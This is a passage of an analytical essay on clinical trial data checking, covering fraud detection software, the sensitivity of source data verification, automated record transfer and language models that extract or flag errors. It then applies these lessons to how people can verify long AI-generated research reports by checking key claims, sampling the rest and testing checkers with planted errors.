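Site visits couldn't settle whether this was fraud, although people often describe it as a fraud that visits missed. Inconsistencies in the centre's forms had made the organisers suspicious early on. According to the trial's own report, which Venet and colleagues quote, neither intensive monitoring nor an outside audit could prove the matter either way. Statisticians examined the centre's data in detail in June 1992. The proof came a year later from blood samples, whose drug levels didn't fit the prescribed doses. Further tests indicated that the samples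 were mixtures of blood from a few individuals. A court later convicted the investigator.

Statistics therefore strengthened the suspicion, and laboratory work confirmed it. In *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, De Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) examined whether modern software could have raised the alarm sooner. They ran 838 tests on each centre, using an analyst who hadn't been told where the fraud was. Most of the authors worked for CluePoints, which sells the software, and one worked for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim.

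The software flagged five centres and ranked the fraudulent one second. That centre had reported no minor side effects, and its patients' pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results varied far too little. When the researchers reran the analysis on earlier versions of the data, the centre first crossed the threshold in May 1991, about 13 months before the actual statistical investigation. It had enrolled 205 patients by then.

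Of the other four flagged centres, the one ranked first had done nothing wrong but treated older, sicker patients. The remaining three only just passed the threshold, which corresponds to a probability of 0.05, so about three of the 60 centres should pass by chance even if nothing is wrong anywhere. An investigator using the software in 1991 would have had several centres to look into instead of 60, but could not have told from the scores alone which one was fraudulent.

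The researchers also worked with a finished, cleaned database, which they acknowledge may have made the fraud easier to see. The case was unusually favourable because the centre was large and nearly all its data were false. Poisson's fraud would have been much harder to detect with software, because he falsified data on only a small share of his patients.

### Newer tests, and who ran them

For most statistical methods, there is still little evidence that the sites they flag have real problems. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, reviewed 30 reports on triggers and statistical monitoring. In 21, researchers made some attempt to assess how well their method worked, but most of those reports gave little information on whether the concerns it raised were meaningful. None gave detailed costs for building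 and running the system. Fronc and colleagues note that sponsors don't routinely publish the results of their checks.

The largest newer study, *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024), comes from CluePoints. It covers 1,111 sites, across 159 trials, that the company's software had flagged and the trial teams had investigated. Scores had improved in 83% of cases by the time the teams closed their investigations. In two older trials that hadn't used central monitoring, 56% of flagged sites improved without intervention.

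The 56% shows that many flagged sites drift back toward the average by themselves. The remaining gap of 27 points is hard to interpret. The outcome is the vendor's own score, which shows only that a site's data came to look more like other sites' data. Nobody visited the sites to check whether the data were more accurate. The comparison group also contains only 43 sites, drawn from two trials. One of these, with 60 sites and 7,000 stroke or other neurological patients, appears to be the stroke study.

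The timing of the scoring also favours the software. Trial teams decided when to close an investigation and could wait until the score improved, whereas the researchers scored the comparison sites at the end of the trial. If a site differs slightly but consistently from the others, its score worsens as data accumulate because the test becomes more sensitive. Some comparison sites may therefore have received worse scores even though their data had not changed in quality.

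In a March 2026 study, *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials*, Tiikkainen, Collin and Koneswarakantha tested a free program called CTAS on data from 15 finished trials. They work for Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim and Roche, and Bayer originally developed the program, so they weren't independent, although they weren't selling it. They planted errors in the data of three randomly chosen sites at a time, so they knew which sites should be flagged. They repeated this 100 times for each trial and compared three ways of flagging sites.

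Flagging any site with an unusual average caught nearly all the large errors but raised many false alarms, partly because one odd patient can make a small site look strange. A standard test that compares whole distributions raised almost no false alarms but missed more altered sites than any other method. Mixed-effects models gave the best balance but caught fewer than half the altered sites for two kinds of error that can be signs of invented data: readings that depended too heavily on the previous reading, and patients whose overall pattern of results was odd.

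The false alarm rates in this test are probably lower than a sponsor would see in a real trial. Before planting the errors, Tiikkainen and colleagues shuffled patients among the sites to remove any genuine differences between them. This made it clear which sites the program should flag, but it also left no centres like the one in the stroke study whose patients really were older and sicker.

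## How reliable is the checker, human or machine?

Tiikkainen and colleagues could count the errors their program missed because they had planted those errors themselves. Monitors are rarely tested this way. Hamidi and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2022 for studies of how well SDV works. They kept 28 articles, 16 of which reported numbers. None measured SDV's sensitivity, the share of real errors that a check detects.

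All 16 studies compared one check with another. Some counted the errors that one check missed and another found later. Others counted how many of the monitors' findings led to a change in the database. Neither count includes errors that every check missed. ADAMON came closest to measuring sensitivity, though only for consent. Auditors found 76 consent faults in addition to the 432 that monitors had recorded, so the monitors had caught about 85% of the known faults.

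Hamidi and colleagues point out that trials have to keep calibration records for every device they use, but no rule requires sponsors to test the people who do SDV.

### Why a match proves so little

If a nurse measures a blood pressure of 150 but writes 130 in the notes, and the site copies 130 onto the form, the monitor will find that the two records agree, and nobody can measure that day's blood pressure again to check.

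Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* that agreement between two records may go along with accuracy but doesn't measure it. Researchers can check a few facts, such as a death, against an independent record like a registry, but most values have no such record.

The alternative is to plant errors. In *Evaluating the evaluators*, Manasco and Bhatt (2022) want the industry to build shared datasets with known errors and run every monitoring method on them, so that sponsors could compare the methods' detection and false alarm rates. This would measure how well monitors spot a mismatch, but not whether they would catch a mistake like the nurse's, unless the dataset also contained clues that a careful reader could use to catch it.

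### People who copy and people who inspect

Hamidi and colleagues expect SDV to be about as error-prone as copying data from medical records in the first place, because both tasks require someone to find a fact in a long record and interpret it.

Garza and colleagues pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. People copying from medical records got 6.57% of values wrong on average, with individual results ranging from 0.7% to 27.8%. One person typing a completed form into a database got only 0.29% of values wrong, and the rate was 0.14% when two people typed the form independently and a third settled the differences. Most errors therefore seem to come from finding and interpreting information in the record rather than from typing it.

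These papers are old, and the review leaves out electronic forms, which can reject some errors on entry. But two newer studies give almost the same figure for copying by hand. *Electronic Source Data Transcription for Electronic Case Report Forms in China* found errors in 6.7% of 51,424 values, and *Evaluation of the clinical application effect of eSource record tools* found errors in 6.2% of values on first entry.

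Much lower rates are possible. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* describes a study that trained its staff formally and checked their work throughout. Its error rate was 2.57%, or 1.04% if fields that were correctly left blank count as values. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* reports a source-to-database error rate of 0.14% in an American network of addiction trials. Sites and counting rules differ so much that a sponsor can't assume a published rate applies to its own trial.

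Research on factory inspection gives a rough idea of how often people miss what they are looking for. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the usual error rate at 20 to 30%, with misses much more common than false alarms. Garza and colleagues quote a similar range, 16.4 to 30%, but both papers rely partly on the same 1975 book. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a newer experiment in which 82 inspectors examined 140 precision parts for nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. Using the inspectors' own confidence to decide which parts needed a second look didn't work well.

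In *A comparison of error detection rates*, Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003) studied a task closer to comparing a form with a hospital chart than to finding flaws in metal parts. Two operators typed 560 case report forms from a Japanese kidney transplant registry into a database and made 358 known errors in 104,720 fields. The researchers then tried two ways of finding the errors. In one, an operator typed the forms again and the researchers compared the two versions. In the other, one operator read the typed data aloud while another followed along on the form.

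| Share of errors found | Different operator checks | Same operator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the form again | 88.3% | 69.0% |
| Reading aloud | 59.5% | 39.9% |

People were much worse at catching their own errors, perhaps because someone who misreads a scrawled 7 as a 1 will often do it again. The true figures may be even lower, since the 358 errors don't include any that nobody detected. In a small university experiment, *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (2011), checking by eye alone left ten times as many errors as reading aloud.

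Kawado's operators had an easier task than monitors do, because the form and the screen showed the same fields, whereas a monitor first has to find each value in the notes. But a monitor checking only a date of death will probably take more care over it than an operator reading out the 187 fields on each form.

### What is left after checking

The error rate after checking depends on three numbers. Call the starting error rate *e*, the share of values checked *f*, and the sensitivity of the check *s*. If the checked values are a random sample, the monitor sees a share *f* of the errors and recognises a share *s* of those. If the site then corrects every error the monitor finds and nobody introduces new ones, the rate left is

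*e*(1 − *fs*).

If 1% of a trial's values are wrong and monitors have a sensitivity of 0.7, full checking has a 70% chance of catching any particular error and leaves 0.3% of values wrong. Checking a random 20% of values has a 14% chance (0.2 × 0.7) of catching it and leaves 0.86% wrong. No study has shown that monitors have a sensitivity of 0.7, but it lies within the range that Kawado and colleagues measured.

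The table gives the same calculation for other sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | Left after full checking | Left after checking 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.80% | 0.80 points |
| 0.7 | 0.30% | 0.86% | 0.56 points |
| 0.4 | 0.60% | 0.92% | 0.32 points |
| 0.1 | 0.90% | 0.98% | 0.08 points |

Checking a 20% sample does little to clean the data, even if the monitor catches every error. Its main use is to show whether a site has a problem that needs more checking. Sensitivity also matters for this. A monitor who catches 70% of errors and finds errors in 0.7% of the sampled values should estimate the real rate at about 1%, but can do this only if someone has measured the monitor's sensitivity.

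Wrong corrections can cancel the benefit of checking. In this example, full checking corrects errors in 0.7% of all values. If the monitor also caused the site to change about 0.7% of the correct values to wrong ones, the database would have about as many errors as before. Queries give some protection because the site looks at the record again before changing anything.

### Do full and partial checking look alike because both miss so much?

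The Cochrane review found little difference between reduced and full monitoring. Hamidi and colleagues suggest this could be because SDV itself has a high error rate. If SDV finds few errors, doing less of it would make little difference.

The formula supports this logic, because the gap between full checking and a 20% sample is 0.8 × *e* × *s*, which shrinks in proportion to the sensitivity, *s*. But the gap nearly vanishes only when the sensitivity is very low. At 0.4, the worst result in the Japanese experiment, full checking still leaves a third fewer errors than the sample does.

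Full verification does miss things. In the British cancer trial, for example, monitors failed to record 29 serious adverse events. In Andersen and colleagues' three drug trials, 0.27% of fully verified values and 0.53% of partly verified values were still wrong, which allows a rough estimate of the share of errors that monitors catch. If both groups started with the same error rate and monitors checked none of the second group, they caught 1 − 0.27/0.53, or about 49%, of the errors in the values they checked. If they checked a fifth of the second group, the estimate rises to 55%. Both estimates could be too low, because the fully verified group probably had more errors to begin with, or too high, because the second check may also have missed errors that are hard to spot.

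A monitor who misses about half the errors is not very reliable. Still, the error rates left after full and partial verification differed by a factor of two in those trials, so low sensitivity probably isn't the main reason that reduced monitoring did so well elsewhere.

Other explanations fit the evidence better. ADAMON's auditors mostly counted faults such as missed tests, which even a monitor who noticed every one couldn't have undone. Random errors also mostly cancel out in large randomised trials, however good the monitors are.

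Low starting error rates also narrow the gap between full and partial checking. In ICON6, Embleton-Thirsk and colleagues found errors in 36 of 7,686 key values when they compared the database with the forms. At that error rate and a sensitivity of 0.7, full checking would leave 0.14% of values wrong and checking a 20% sample would leave 0.40%, a difference of one value in 380. But 30 of the 36 errors concerned the reporting of serious adverse events, of which there were only 571. A low average error rate can therefore hide a problem in one important kind of data.

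Hamidi and colleagues also warn that sponsors shouldn't reduce SDV without knowing its sensitivity. This is in slight tension with their other argument. The less sensitive SDV is, the less a sponsor loses by cutting it, whereas a highly sensitive check is worth paying for. A sponsor would therefore want to know the sensitivity before deciding.

### Taking data straight from the record

If software transfers a value from the hospital's electronic record to the case report form, nobody copies it by hand, so there is much less for SDV to find. A computer can confirm that the two values are identical. Hamidi and colleagues recommend moving toward automatic transfer. They aren't neutral, since several of them work for drug companies and one for a trial software company, but the reasoning is sound for values that the hospital stores in a structured form.

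In the *TransFAIR study*, Ammour, Griffon and colleagues (2023) tested a data transfer system in real trials run by three drug companies. Staff entered the data by hand as usual, while the system filled a second copy of the database from the hospital's records, with an investigator approving each transfer. The analysis covered five trials at two hospitals, in Madrid and in Meldola, Italy. The researchers dropped a sixth trial, in Paris, because most of its source data were on paper.

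The system was meant to handle demographics, vital signs, laboratory results and other medicines. Out of 15,497 such values:

- 6,143 (39.6%) were the same in both databases
- 7,444 (48.0%) were missing from the transferred one
- 339 (2.2%) differed
- 1,571 (10.1%) were missing from the one that staff had filled in by hand.

When both databases had a value, the two differed about 5% of the time, and either could be wrong. Missing data was a much bigger problem. Many of the gaps were trivial, such as the box for recording whether a blood sample was taken, which staff tick by hand even when the result is already there. Others were harder to fix. Only 7.7% of the data on other medicines transferred correctly, because doctors often describe these medicines in letters, or someone outside the hospital prescribed them.

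The project's goal was to transfer 15% of all trial data accurately, and the paper reports 16.9%. But 6,143 data points are 14.8% of the 41,424 that the paper gives as the five trials' total, so whether the project met its goal depends on which total is used. Drug companies and the system's maker were partners in the project.

Later systems cover more of the data. *Feasibility assessment of an EHR-integrated research platform for prospective data collection* describes one in community cancer clinics that could in principle transfer 91% of 43,941 values. Staff still typed in 33% of the values, including about a quarter of those the system could have transferred.

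At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, five data managers each spent an hour entering laboratory results and vital signs by hand, then an hour doing so with transfer software a week later. They entered 58% more data with the software, according to *Evaluating the impact of electronic health record to electronic data capture*. Errors fell by 99%, according to the hospital's own announcement, *MSK Presents Significant Data Study Findings to FDA*. That is believable for numbers a machine copies from one field to another. But the hospital helped develop the system, and ten hours of work on the easiest kinds of data can't show how well it would handle other kinds.

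Transfer also copies mistakes in the source record. In *Evaluation of the clinical application effect of eSource record tools*, the clinicians' original notes contained wrong numbers and dates. A perfect transfer would have copied all of these errors into the trial database, and a perfect SDV check would have passed them.

### Language models that fill in the form

Much of the data a trial needs is in free text, which simple transfer can't handle. Older language software can extract some of it. In the Chinese eye study that measured hand copying, such software got 98.2% of 2,400 values right and failed mostly on words missing from its dictionary. Large language models don't need such a dictionary, but people still did most of the copying for registries in 2026, according to *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* (Posta, Figler and colleagues, 2026).

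*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports a test on radiation oncology notes. The model took 16 seconds per note, and its answers matched the existing database for 83.8% of values in the test set. For 8.6%, it disagreed with the database about a specific value. The researchers also reviewed the database by hand and found that about 7.5% of its values were wrong, so some of these disagreements may have been mistakes by the people who built the database.

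The same difficulty affects a larger study by Flatiron Health, a cancer data company, which used a system based on Anthropic's Claude to find when patients' cancer got worse in records covering 14 types of cancer. Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025) reports that the resulting estimates of time without progression were nearly identical to those from trained human abstractors. This is a good result for anyone who wants the overall estimate, but it doesn't show how often the model was right about individual patients, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a survival curve, as they did in the British cancer trial. The human abstractors may also have made errors.

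Realistic test material is scarce. *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* (2026) points out that earlier work relied on partly machine-generated data, and provides real notes from an Italian emergency department paired with completed forms.

### Language models that look for errors

Most studies of error detection use planted errors, so researchers can calculate true sensitivity, which no one can do for SDV. The third row comes from a study of GPT-4 by Gertz and colleagues, summarised in the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*.

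| Where the errors were planted | Sensitivity of models | Sensitivity of people |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data from a cancer trial | 97.5% | 85.2% alone, 88.9% with the model |
| Synthetic cancer discharge summaries | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.8%, o4-mini-high 87.8%, Gemma 3 27B 35.6% | 47.8% |
| 200 radiology reports | GPT-4 82.7% | 89.3% (senior radiologists), 80.0% (other radiologists) |

The second row comes from a study by Peter May and colleagues, described in Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026). The cancer specialists found fewer than half the errors, and the best model found nearly all. Gemma, the only model tested that a hospital could run on its own computers, did worse than the specialists. That matters because hospitals may not be willing to send patients' notes to an outside company. All these models are from 2025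 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

The study in the first row is the closest to trial work. Purri, Patel and Deurell (2025), in *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning*, had ten experienced reviewers look for errors such as a drug that didn't suit the side effect it was meant to treat, or nausea rated "mild" that put someone in hospital. Each reviewer worked for half an hour with a spreadsheet, then half an hour with the AI software. With the software, they reviewed about six times as many records correctly. Their sensitivity hardly changed, but the share of flagged problems that weren't real fell from 55% to 7%.

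All three authors work for Octozi, the company that makes the software. The reviewers always used the spreadsheet first, and before the second session they practised on data with known errors, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The error counts are also small. The paper's percentages imply that reviewers found 29 of the 34 errors in the records they got to without the software, and 96 of 108 with it.

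The model alone found 97.5% of errors, more than the reviewers did when they used it, apparently because they sometimes rejected correct flags. They also rejected most of its false alarms, which had made up 23% of its flags. Having a person approve each flag may therefore lower sensitivity, and a sponsor that worries most about missed safety events might not accept that in exchange for fewer false alarms.

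False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real trial, where errors are much rarer. Nearly half the records the reviewers classified contained an error. With the software, they caught 89% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 6% of the correct records. If 100 of 10,000 values were wrong, reviewers with the same accuracy would find 89 of them and raise about 600 false alarms, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. *Train-Time and Test-Time Computation in Large Language Models for Error Detection* found that even in a test on medical records with errors, about 38% of GPT-4's flags were wrong, as were 45% of those from o1, a later OpenAI model.

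In these tests, the models looked for contradictions within a document or a database, which is not SDV. A plausible but wrong date shows up only when someone compares it with the source. One radiology study did include such a comparison. A commercial program had flagged 898 reports for possibly confusing left and right, and only 36% of the flags were correct. A language model that reread the reports judged 97.4% of them correctly, and 98.3% when it could also query the scan. But the test covered only reports that the commercial program had flagged, so nobody knows how many mix-ups both of them missed.

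## Which lessons carry over to checking long AI outputs?

An AI research tool can write a report of 200 claims in minutes, with a cited source for each. Like a trial's sponsor, the person who requested the report then has far more to check than they have time for.

Checking already takes up a good part of the time that AI saves. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, though the later stages include experiments and data collection as well as checking.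 Google, which sells AI, co-led the survey, and the participants came from online panels that may have attracted frequent AI users.

OpenAI's figures suggest that people accept a lot of AI output without checking it. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists and found that the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests. The share they checked could be lower, because a follow-up could be a request for clarification or revision, or higher, because they may also have checked output outside the chat.

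None of the trial studies in the earlier sections tested AI reports, so applying their results here is an inference. Several of the sources below give similar advice on other grounds.

### Matching the parts

Suppose a hospital asks an AI tool whether to switch to a new blood thinner. The tool's report contains 200 claims, of which 190 are background. The conclusion depends on the other ten, which include how many strokes the drug prevents, how often patients bleed, what it costs and who can't take it.

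| In a trial | In the AI report |
|---|---|
| Value on the case report form | Claim |
| Source data | The cited page, or the log of what the tool did |
| Critical data | The ten claims that carry the conclusion |
| Source data verification | Comparing a claim with the cited page |
| Source data review | Reading the cited studies to judge whether the report uses them fairly |
| Central monitoring | Automatic checks for dead links or numbers that disagree |

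The errors can look very similar too. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tested AI tools on investment research, describes a report that dated the UK competition regulator's closure of an investigation into Amazon to February 2024. The cited page gives 3 November. Like the wrong years of death in the British cancer trial, the February date is plausible, and a reader would have to open the source to catch the error. Between 10 and 20% of the claims in these reports could not be confirmed from their citations.

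As in trials, a discrepancy doesn't always mean that the reported value is wrong. Another report gave the right price for a company takeover but cited a page that had never existed. A claim can also match its source exactly and still be unreliable because the source is outdated or disputed.

### Check every claim that carries the conclusion

Two of the sources draw this lesson themselves. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in systematic reviews, calls for people to verify every value critical to the review's synthesis. Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, recommend checking primary outcomes and key effects in the most influential trials, and only a risk-based sample of the rest. Zhang and Fu say they haven't tested their proposals.

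Checking only the ten claims could save a lot of expert time. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts spent over 400 hours, including repeat checks, on 944 claims from AI research reports, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, the hospital would need about 85 hours to check all 200 claims and a little over four to check the ten. This is a rough estimate because some claims take much longer than others. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a brief response can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

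Someone also has to pick the ten. Like a sponsor, the hospital could list the facts that would change its decision before it reads the report. Otherwise, the report's emphasis will influence the list. Software may eventually help. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of how well programs identify which of a coding agent's decisions its user should verify.

### How much do people catch?

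Huang and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment. They recruited specialists with PhD-level expertise who had published in the field, and gave them AI reports on research questions the specialists had proposed. The specialists checked about 40 claims per report, which the researchers had picked for importance and risk. The researchers hid claims with known answers among these, and had put errors in most of the hidden claims. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to get full pay.

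The specialists judged only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Of these claims, 120 contained planted errors, so the specialists must have caught between 64 and 87 of the errors, or roughly 53 to 73%. Marking every hidden claim as wrong would have scored 84%, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the specialists didn't know how many were false. Still, even motivated experts working in their own fields may have missed almost half the planted errors.

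The specialists did much better with help from an AI fact-checker. In three further rounds, it gave its own verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided each dispute. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first of these rounds and 90.9% after the third. In the first, the specialists accepted the software's correction on 32 of the 40 claims where they had been wrong and it was right. They also accepted its verdict on four of the 23 claims where they had been right and it was wrong. Some of the gain may have come just from rechecking the claims.

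The specialists and the software were both wrong about another 16 claims, and that round fixed none of them. Any plan in which people check only what software flags as wrong has this weakness.

The same study comes closest to comparing full with partial checking. Using the recorded decisions, the researchers calculated what would have happened if the specialists had settled only a random share of the disputes in each round. Settling a quarter would have given a final accuracy of 76.2%, half 85.3%, and three-quarters 89.5%, compared with 90.9% for all of them. Settling the last quarter therefore added only 1.4 percentage points, at least when the software kept improving and could raise a dispute again in the next round.

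In systematic reviews, researchers copy results out of published studies, which is closer to filling in a case report form. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared people working alone with people verifying a model's extractions in six reviews then under way. The adjudicators didn't know which method had produced which data.

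Three smaller studies also had people check data a model had extracted. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* covered two health reviews. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* was a randomised crossover trial, so participants worked both with and without the model. In *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions*, a review of treatments for children, two people checked everything the model had extracted, one after the other.

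| Study | Size | Accuracy or changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | 9,341 values from 63 studies | 91.0% correct with the model, 89.0% without | Median saving of 41 minutes per study |
| *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* | Two reviews | Model agreed with people on 91% and 89% of items | Under 14 minutes per study, 22 fewer than by hand |
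| *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* | 20 items | No errors with or without the model | 27.5 minutes with the model, 34.5 without |
| *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions* | 76 publications | Minor changes to 43 | – |

The time saving in the crossover trial could be due to chance. The savings elsewhere look real, but 9% of Gartlehner and colleagues' values were still wrong after a person had checked them all. Major errors made up 2.5% of the values with the model and 2.7% without it. The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't necessarily make the person checking them more accurate.

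### Sample the rest to find repeated mistakes

After checking the ten, the hospital might pick 20 of the other 190 claims at random. If all 20 are right, how much should that reassure it?

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give a formula. Let *p* be the probability, before any checking, that a report has no false claims, and let *q* be the chance that a report with false claims passes the check anyway. After a pass, the probability that the report has no false claims is

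*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The table applies this to the 190 claims. It assumes that the hospital starts at 50%, that a bad report has exactly the number of false claims shown, and that the checker recognises every false claim in the sample.

| False claims in a bad report | Chance that a sample of 20 finds one or more | Probability of no false claims after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 56% |
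| 10 | 68% | 76% |
| 30 | 97% | 97% |

A clean sample therefore does almost nothing to rule out a couple of stray errors. If the checker catches only 70% of the false claims in the sample, the 20% chance in the first row falls to 14%. Even with a perfect checker, the hospital would have to check 95 of the 190 claims to be 80% sure that there weren't two false ones.

Length makes this worse. Bańka and Chudziak simulated checks of five claims on sets that contained two false ones. When they increased the set from 10 claims to 80 by adding true claims, the share of sets that passed rose from 22% to 88%. They advise checking more claims as reports get longer, or limiting the length. Limiting the length seems better for the hospital, which probably doesn't need 190 background claims.

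Sampling works much better for mistakes that repeat than for isolated ones, and AI mistakes often repeat. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* reports that a model got 98 of 1,873 items wrong when extracting data from trials, and 79 of those errors concerned numbers of participants. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, 25% of extracted costs were incorrect, compared with 9% of patient characteristics.

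Suppose 30 of the tool's claims contain errors such as stating that a treatment halves the risk of a stroke when, in the source, it halves the risk of a minor symptom. The sample will almost certainly include one of these claims. The reader should then check every claim about risk, including any of the ten that a first reader had passed. The same rule applies to a faulty variable at a trial site. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* also suggests this kind of targeted review.

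*Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients* (Devane, Briel and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete plan for checking AI-extracted data, including when to check more. People verify 200 randomly chosen items or 10% of the total, whichever is greater. The extraction passes if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the discrepancy rate is at most 8%. If it fails, or if the measured rate is above 5%, they enlarge the sample. They change or retrain the model if three attempts don't fix the problem, and check everything by hand if the final rate is still above 5%.

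The plan is stricter than its designers seem to have intended. In a sample of 200, ten discrepancies push the top of the interval just over 8%, so at most nine are allowed. An extraction with a true discrepancy rate of 5% would meet that limit less than half the time, whereas the designers write that it would pass about 80% of the time. It could still pass with a larger sample, and being too strict only adds work.

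The plan also counts every item equally, which may be fine for a catalogue of the outcomes that trials have measured. But in the hospital's report, a 5% error rate would mean ten false claims, and how serious that is would depend heavily on which claims were false.

A second AI model could check all 190 claims cheaply, but its verdicts need checking too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out when an AI judge helps to estimate an error rate. The judge's verdicts have to be calibrated against human ones, and if the calibration leaves too much uncertainty, it is better to have people check randomly chosen claims, however much their time costs.

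### Test the checker with planted errors

Trials rarely plant known errors, but AI researchers often do, as with Huang and colleagues' hidden claims. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, introducing one known error, and comparing the results of a neutral request with those of an explicit instruction to audit.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran 11 AI reviewers on them. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, so the reviewers often missed different errors. The best one made 512 comments. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have identified real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Litvak used an AI judge to match comments to planted errors and spot-checked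 only a few cases. The tests ran between March and June 2026, and newer models would probably catch more.

The hospital could do this on a small scale by asking a colleague to alter ten claims before the checker starts and restore them afterwards. One report would give only a rough estimate, because a checker who catches seven of the ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A hospital that orders a report every week could pool the results and have a useful estimate within a few months.

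Even experts may disagree about the right answer. In *NewsBench* (2026), fact-checkers rechecked over 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. They found that in 60% of cases the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. Planted errors avoid much of this problem because someone knows exactly what was changed.

For AI-written code, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether the people responsible understand the work. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, and those people have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, development of that piece stops until they can. The proposal is untested. It is more like an audit of a trial site than like SDV.

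Bodkin and colleagues also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. This fits their worry that the volume of output could overwhelm reviewers well before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It doesn't prove that people review less carefully, because automatic checks may now handle the routine faults that reviewers used to comment on.

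### Make claims easy to trace

Finding one number in a 60-page study is much like a monitor's search through a thick set of hospital notes. Zhang and Fu suggest that every AI recommendation should come with a table linking each statement to the passage that supports it, plus a note of which databases the tool searched and what it couldn't access. Links to exact passages might cut the time needed to check the ten claims to much less than four hours, though nobody seems to have measured this.

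For some work, a computer can do part of the checking on its own. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), a model proposes assumptions, a scientist approves or rejects each one, and the proof-checking program Lean checks the logic that follows. Across four example tasks, the scientist typically read about 30 lines while Lean checked about 300. Lean will accept a valid proof from a false assumption, so a mistake at the start still gets through, as it does when hospital data is transferred automatically. Lean also can't check most of the claims about a blood thinner, because they can't be written as proofs.

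### Where the comparison breaks down

**A trial averages over many patients, but a report's conclusion may depend on every claim in a chain of reasoning.** Random errors in a large trial mostly cancel out. But if each of the hospital's ten claims has a 5% chance of being false and the conclusion needs them all, there is only a 60% chance that all ten are true. A checker who finds and corrects 70% of the errors raises that to 86%.

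A second checker who also catches 70% would raise it to 96% if the two checkers' misses were unrelated. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people tend to find the same claims difficult. The second check would take about four more hours, which is probably a better use of time than sampling another ten background claims.

Checking claims one at a time may still not be enough. *VITAL* (2026) reports interviews with 18 specialists in drug development and AI, some of whom noted that steps that look correct can add up to a bad result. For example, the stroke and bleeding figures might both be right but come from trials in very different patients, which would make subtracting one from the other meaningless.

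**Repeated mistakes don't cancel out.** If the tool consistently overstates benefits, all its claims about benefits will be wrong in the same direction. A randomised trial has some protection when both groups share a mistake, as with the blood pressure grades in ICON6, but a report has none. Repeated mistakes are easier to find than stray ones, but they do more damage if they are missed.

**Checking a sample of claims can't reveal what a report omits.** All 200 claims could match their sources even if the report left out the one trial in which patients with weak kidneys bled heavily. The seven planted errors that all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no reviewer asked about it.

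Omission was also the most common error in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, both with and without AI. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that models extracting data for reviews were precise but often left out key information, though tailored instructions improved completeness by up to 15%. Zhang and Fu note that an AI system for writing clinical guidelines found only about 79% of the relevant studies in one test.

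The trial evidence suggests two remedies, though applying them to AI outputs is an inference. The hospital could borrow I-SPY COVID's checklist idea and make the tool answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether any trial found more bleeding and where the tool searched. Sites in TEMPER sometimes answered such questions wrongly, so someone should also search for contrary evidence before reading the tool's report.

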